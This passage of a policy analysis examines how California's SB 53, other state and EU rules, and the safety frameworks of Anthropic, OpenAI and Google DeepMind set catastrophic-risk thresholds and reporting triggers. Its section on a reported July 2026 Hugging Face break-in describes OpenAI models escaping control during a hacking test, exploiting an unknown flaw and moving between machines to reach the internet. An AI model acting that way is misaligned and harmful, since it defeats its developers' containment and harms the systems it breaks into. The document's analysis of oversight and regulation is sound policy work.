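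The law defines how large a catastrophe is, but not how likely it must be before the risk is "material". Righetti estimates that AI of a certain ability would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. One company might consider that increase material, while another might set its limit at 5 percent. American aviation rules settle such disputes by setting a numerical limit.

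The definition does include something like the comparison group in an uplift trial, because it excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a language model. This exclusion makes sense if the model repeats a textbook. It is harder to apply when the model finds the right page among thousands and explains a failed experiment, because the model may provide real help even if each fact is public.

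SB 53 requires a large developer to define the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and to describe how it tests for them. The state sets the number of operations at which this duty begins and the number of deaths it wants to prevent, but the company has to estimate how capability leads to deaths. It may choose any method, provided that it publishes the method and follows it.

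The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, even if the new model was far below 10^26 operations. This was useful because distillation can copy models cheaply. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The current version applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

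Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits could make companies' own thresholds more reliable, but only if auditors may question where a company set its thresholds as well as whether it followed them.

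CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. This helps explain why the states specify so little about how capability relates to harm, since companies had no agreed method for relating the two that lawmakers could copy.

### How the Hugging Face break-in escaped the law

In July 2026, six months after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's frontier models escaped the company's control and broke into Hugging Face. This is close to what the law's drafters had in mind. The state nevertheless said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

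KQED blames SB 53's definition of harm and its exclusion for safety tests. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says that California's own review, published in November 2026, blames reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold. The text of the law settles most of this, because developers must report only four kinds of incident, and only if they involve a model above that threshold.

| Reportable incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
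|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | Right kind of conduct, but no sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

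The exclusion for tests applies only to the deception category, and only if the developer designed the test to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. According to KQED, the models found an unknown flaw in the one internal service that could reach outside, then moved from machine to machine until they found an internet connection. Nobody had told them to do that, so the exclusion may not apply. A more likely obstacle to placing the incident in the deception category is that exploiting a software flaw might not count as deceiving anyone.

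The harm definition therefore explains the gap better than either alternative. Even if California had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations or abolished it, the incident would not have fallen under the first three categories, because it caused too little damage. OpenAI would have had to report it if California required reports of any break-in by a frontier model, as long as at least one of the models involved had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

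McCandlish's explanation could also be true. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below SB 53's compute threshold, which determines whether the law covers a model. If every OpenAI model in the break-in was also below it, SB 53 wouldn't have applied even if people had died. But changing the threshold alone would not have made this incident reportable under the first three categories.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises a state review on which four outside experts advised. The review recommends more incident reporting, which would help with small harms, and baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the compute threshold less important. It also recommends letting the state order an emergency shutdown and cap AI's use in designing its own successors. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra,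 has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January.

The review grew out of Newsom's September order. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, had already asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

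Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that SB 53 was still a strong law. By September he was saying that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. He has a good case on this incident, because SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. The EU's Code of Practice also expects signatories, including OpenAI, to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, with no minimum death toll or dollar loss.

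The incident that involved the kind of conduct SB 53 covers was too small to qualify, and the law would probably have missed the larger losses too, because they involved other kinds of conduct. The Binance theft was more than six times the dollar limit, but people directed it, and the law covers theft by a model only when there is no meaningful human oversight. About 120 children died at the school in Minab, but officers approved the targets, and the law excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Robodebt did not involve a frontier model.

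### The rules on the five tests

The number of operations and a company's revenue are easy to check, but neither has a known relation to harm. The only quantity in the rules that measures harm directly is available only after the harm has happened.

| Trigger | Measurable before the harm | More means more harm | Known shape and error | Holds across settings | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
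| EU: 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Roughly, if methods are similar | No | No | Partly, because the Commission can designate models below the line |
| EU: Annex XIII criteria | Mostly | Probably | No | Partly, because they include users | Fairly, because no single number decides |
| California: 10^26 operations | Yes | Roughly, if methods are similar | No | No | No, because more efficient methods avoid it |
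| State laws and House draft: revenue | Yes, from the previous year | Weakly, through the number of users | No | No | Partly, because SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue |
| Anthropic's proposal: 10^25 FLOP with revenue or spending | Yes | Weakly | No | No | Partly, because a company would have to stay small |
| California: deaths or dollars | No | Yes, by definition | Not needed | Yes | Partly, because people can dispute the model's contribution |

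The EU does somewhat better than California because officials can override its threshold. But they have no formula for doing so, and their judgement could be worse than a crude rule that everyone can check.

Supporters of these laws can reply that a trigger for scrutiny doesn't have to measure harm. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about risk that can improve later policies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls required transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the legislature cites in SB 53, aimed to ground policy in empirical research, historical analysis and simulations.

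How much a regulator needs to know depends on what the trigger requires. A duty is worth its cost if

p × L × r > c

where p is the chance of a catastrophe, L is the loss, r is the share of the risk that the duty removes and c is what the duty costs. Suppose that testing a model and publishing the results costs $2 million and removes a tenth of the risk of a $1 billion loss. The duty is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 2 percent, and a regulator could reasonably guess which side of 2 percent a frontier model is on.

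An emergency shutdown is different because officials would need estimates of both the probability of a loss (p) and its size (L) for a particular model, which the missing yield-to-damage function would provide. If a shutdown would cost users and the developer $5 billion and remove all of the risk, even a certain loss of $1 billion would not justify it, and a $100 billion loss would justify it only if its probability were above 5 percent. The defence works well for SB 53 as it stands, but not for a law that let the state shut down any model above a certain number of operations. Anthropic's framework partly avoids this problem by using compute to decide who must be tested and an assessment of the remaining risk to decide which models an agency may block.

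The defence also doesn't justify the $1 billion limit on incident reports. If the law is meant to collect evidence, it should require reports of small harms too, since the powder manufacturers built their table from explosions of every size. In the earlier example, where each AI incident costs at least $10,000 and the tail is as heavy as that for nuclear accidents, only about one incident in 3,200 would cost more than $1 billion, while one in 25 would cost more than $1 million. Lowering the limit to $1 million would give the state about 126 times as many loss reports, but it would also have to ask for more information in each. SB 53 requires the reporting form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally, but not the model's training compute, its test scores or the size of the loss.

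## Thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

California's SB 53 leaves each large developer to decide how capable a model must be before it could cause a catastrophe. Companies record these decisions in safety frameworks, which describe dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one calls for. Stelling, Murray and colleagues count twelve companies that have published one (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. But vaguer thresholds are harder to violate, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

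Koessler and colleagues advised companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, then set capability thresholds to match. The companies' frameworks contain many capability thresholds but little about how much risk each company accepts.

### What the thresholds say

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has four thresholds, one of which concerns existing chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background, but it doesn't define significant help. Active Site estimated from its trial that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task by 1.42, and a reader of the policy can't tell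 whether that would count as significant.

Anthropic judges that its recent models have crossed this threshold. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the test report Anthropic published with them in September, concludes that they could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to the public with filters that block dangerous requests. Mythos has looser filters, and Anthropic gave it only to people and organisations it had vetted.

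These filters can fail without any change in the model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months, and it revised its view of the past risk from known weapons even though the models' capabilities had not changed.

Anthropic tries to define another threshold, for new weapons, more exactly. It imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent doctorates from leading universities, which would normally have to recruit one of the world's perhaps few hundred top specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist. Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a company can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, "with some uncertainty".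 The exercises in which biologists using Claude did about as well as plant-disease specialists seem relevant, but Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities. Its "high" level for these capabilities resembles Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. A model that reaches this level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

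Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called "critical capability levels". In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels in some areas. According to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and precautions once a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches a critical level. This makes the framework less dependent on where the company sets a single threshold.

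Many frameworks also include conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds such conditions in eight of the twelve, including Meta's but not xAI's.

### Where a size of harm appears

OpenAI limits its framework to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It uses this definition to select which kinds of risk to track. A damage function would also give its results in deaths and dollars, but OpenAI doesn't calculate the expected deaths or losses from a particular model. Two models at the "high" level in biology would have the same label even if one added ten times as many expected deaths as the other.

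Severity is also only one of the five conditions listed in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring a measurable danger makes sense for a framework built on tests, but it excludes any harm that nobody knows how to measure yet, no matter how large.

The definition of harm has already changed what OpenAI tracks. The company dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed out that the earlier version had a "critical" level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a critical level for harmful manipulation that September, covering models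 that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so add to expected harm on a severe scale. The companies may well agree about how persuasive their models are but disagree about whether persuasion can be a severe harm.

| Document | Size of harm | What the size does |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Defines a catastrophic risk |
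| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Selects the risks to track |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation level | Severe, with no figure | Describes the capability |
| Anthropic's threshold for new weapons | Consequences like those of COVID-19, or worse | Describes the weapon |

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a yield-to-damage function, because it refers to expected harm. But it gives no figure for "severe" and no way to calculate the expected harm, so two assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had reached the level.

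Anthropic deliberately avoids setting a general figure for catastrophic risk. Its policy uses the term in what the company calls its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Anthropic addresses the definition in California's SB 53 in a separate document. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the California law but not under Anthropic's policy.

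### One threshold from measurement to decision

In 2026 Anthropic also had to decide whether AI was dramatically speeding up AI research. Its policy treats this as dangerous because faster research could bring all the other threats sooner. This threshold is more quantitative than the others, so it helps show how far measurement can go.

Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if it sees AI capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the baseline rate, provided that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three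 generations of models, whichever is faster.

"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. If developers normally gain a factor of g in a year, then an acceleration of a gives them

yearly gain = g^a

In the policy's example, g is 9, because developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient. Doubling the rate would then mean a gain of 9², or 81-fold. This is much more demanding than doubling researchers' output, since twice the work doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

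Anthropic revised the definition in July. Under the revised definition, the threshold is crossed only if progress gets faster. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI tools restored it to the old pace, AI would have doubled the rate of progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

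According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic then told the public in its August risk report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold yearly gain, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. Estimates of AI progress are not nearly precise enough to distinguish the two.

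According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report conceded that the true factor might plausibly exceed 2, although Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Both phrases fit a best estimate of 1.97, but "less than two" makes the model sound safely below the threshold.

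| Date in 2026 | Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic: acceleration below 2, risk low | Leading indicators, after its best task-based tests had saturated |
| November 5 | METR: models may already have crossed the threshold by July 15 | Anthropic's private data |
| November 9 | Anthropic: Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed it, with uncertainty | An assessment of one model |
| November 10 | Anthropic: the threshold is met | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

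The last two conclusions are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. But the final decision rested on a forecast. Anthropic also had to judge what caused the acceleration, because no test can show how fast the same researchers would have worked without Claude. In August it was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, but it believed that AI had become a key factor in keeping up the faster pace.

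Companies have good reason to base decisions on forecasts, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. Anthropic told investors on November 2 that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. A company that waited for measurements before deciding would make the same mistake.

However, outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Even with full access, researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to interpret that evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the investigation, read the public version and argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026)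 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who worked on the question thought the July models probably had not crossed it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. So crossing it doesn't correspond to any particular amount of danger. That is reasonable for an early warning, but it means even a perfect measurement of acceleration wouldn't give Anthropic an estimate of harm.

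### What happens after the threshold

Anthropic's earlier policies tied thresholds to a promise to stop. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

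The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". Its own plans for automated research include recording all critical AI development, using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and publishing risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that have crossed the automated-research threshold or are about to.

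| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can argue strongly that it is safe | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
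| A rival is close behind and careless, or Anthropic can't tell | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's reason for the last row is that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, and a lone pause could leave the world less safe. But the change also removes the promise when competition is most likely to tempt a company to take risks. Whether the promise applies now depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors as well as on what its model can do, so a test of the model alone could not trigger it.

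Anthropic can still choose to stop. On November 30, twenty days after declaring the threshold met, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its published plan for the threshold doesn't list such a pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still opposes stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues for slowing it instead and proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and the speed of self-improvement.

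Anthropic had also loosened the link between tests and thresholds before 2026. Its 2023 policy tried to set a known margin of error by requiring a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model that passed its tests would still be well short of the threshold. Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024 because researchers couldn't confidently predict how large the buffer should be. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required a broader argument that a model was far enough from the threshold.

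Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that a lab that crosses a threshold will change it in some way that seems harmless. Anthropic did narrow its definition of accelerated research in July, when its own figures were close to the limit. But four months later it declared the threshold met under the narrower definition, which counts against that expectation in this case. Anthropic also publishes a log of its changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some other frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish adaptation from backsliding without such logs.

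### Whether companies should estimate the risk

Companies have a reasonable case for relying on capability thresholds. They can test a model before release without guessing how many people want to start an epidemic. An estimate such as "0.4 percent a year" could also make a guess look like a measurement. Anthropic adds that it found in practice that fixed lists of tests and safeguards were too rigid, because the best tests change often and a test chosen early may miss a new danger.

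But capability judgements also involve guesswork. In February 2026, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate a junior AI researcher's work. It decided the model couldn't, but said ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

The same month, Anthropic announced that its new risk reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August states its main claims in words. It concludes that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that if such misalignment exists, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. Suppose two readers both take "somewhat likely" to mean 60 percent, but one takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 percent and the other 5 percent. The remaining risk is then 0.4 percent for the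 first and 2 percent for the second, a fivefold difference, even though both could agree with everything in the report.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, made a similar complaint, finding that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was "very low". A company worried about false precision should publish a range, as Righetti did for epidemics, rather than an adjective.

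Stelling and colleagues, most of them from SaferAI, make the broader version of this argument. A company that doesn't state how much risk it accepts still accepts some, and how much depends on the safeguards it chooses. Stating the amount would let outsiders question it and notice if the company later raised it. Stelling and colleagues want each framework to pair a sign of danger with a standard for safeguards, and to use a risk model to show why meeting the standard would keep the remaining risk acceptable.

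They graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. In the table below, the best available score is what a company would get by copying the strongest commitment any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best available score |
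|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The overall 54 percent equals the average of the four best available scores, which suggests the four parts count about equally toward the grade. Companies could therefore raise their grades substantially by appointing risk officers and auditors, without learning anything new about how capability leads to harm. The best available score is lowest for analysis, the part where companies would have to explain this link. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it tolerates.

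These grades measure what companies promise in these documents, not how well the promises work or whether companies keep them. SaferAI also builds quantitative risk models, so it predictably marks companies down for lacking them. The grades predate the 2026 revisions, including Anthropic's rewrite. Still, critics who judge by other standards have similar complaints. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considered the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but objected that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

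### Company thresholds on the five tests

Companies choose the tests, interpret the results and hold most of the data. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy ultimately decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't overrule them.

| Threshold | Measurable before the harm | More means more harm | Known shape and error | Holds across settings | Hard to game |
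|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with known weapons | Partly, through uplift trials and expert judgement | Probably | No | No, because filters and users differ | Partly, because "significantly" has no figure |
| Anthropic: pace of AI research | Partly, because the data lag and the cause is uncertain | Plausibly, but METR judged the risk low near the threshold | No | No | No, because Anthropic holds the data and estimates the baseline |
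| OpenAI: severe harm | No, because it only selects risks | Yes, by definition | Not needed | Yes | Partly, because OpenAI decides which risks qualify |
| Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation | Partly, through persuasion experiments | Yes, by definition | No, because "severe" has no figure | No, because persuasion depends on how people meet the AI | Partly, because the company judges what is severe |
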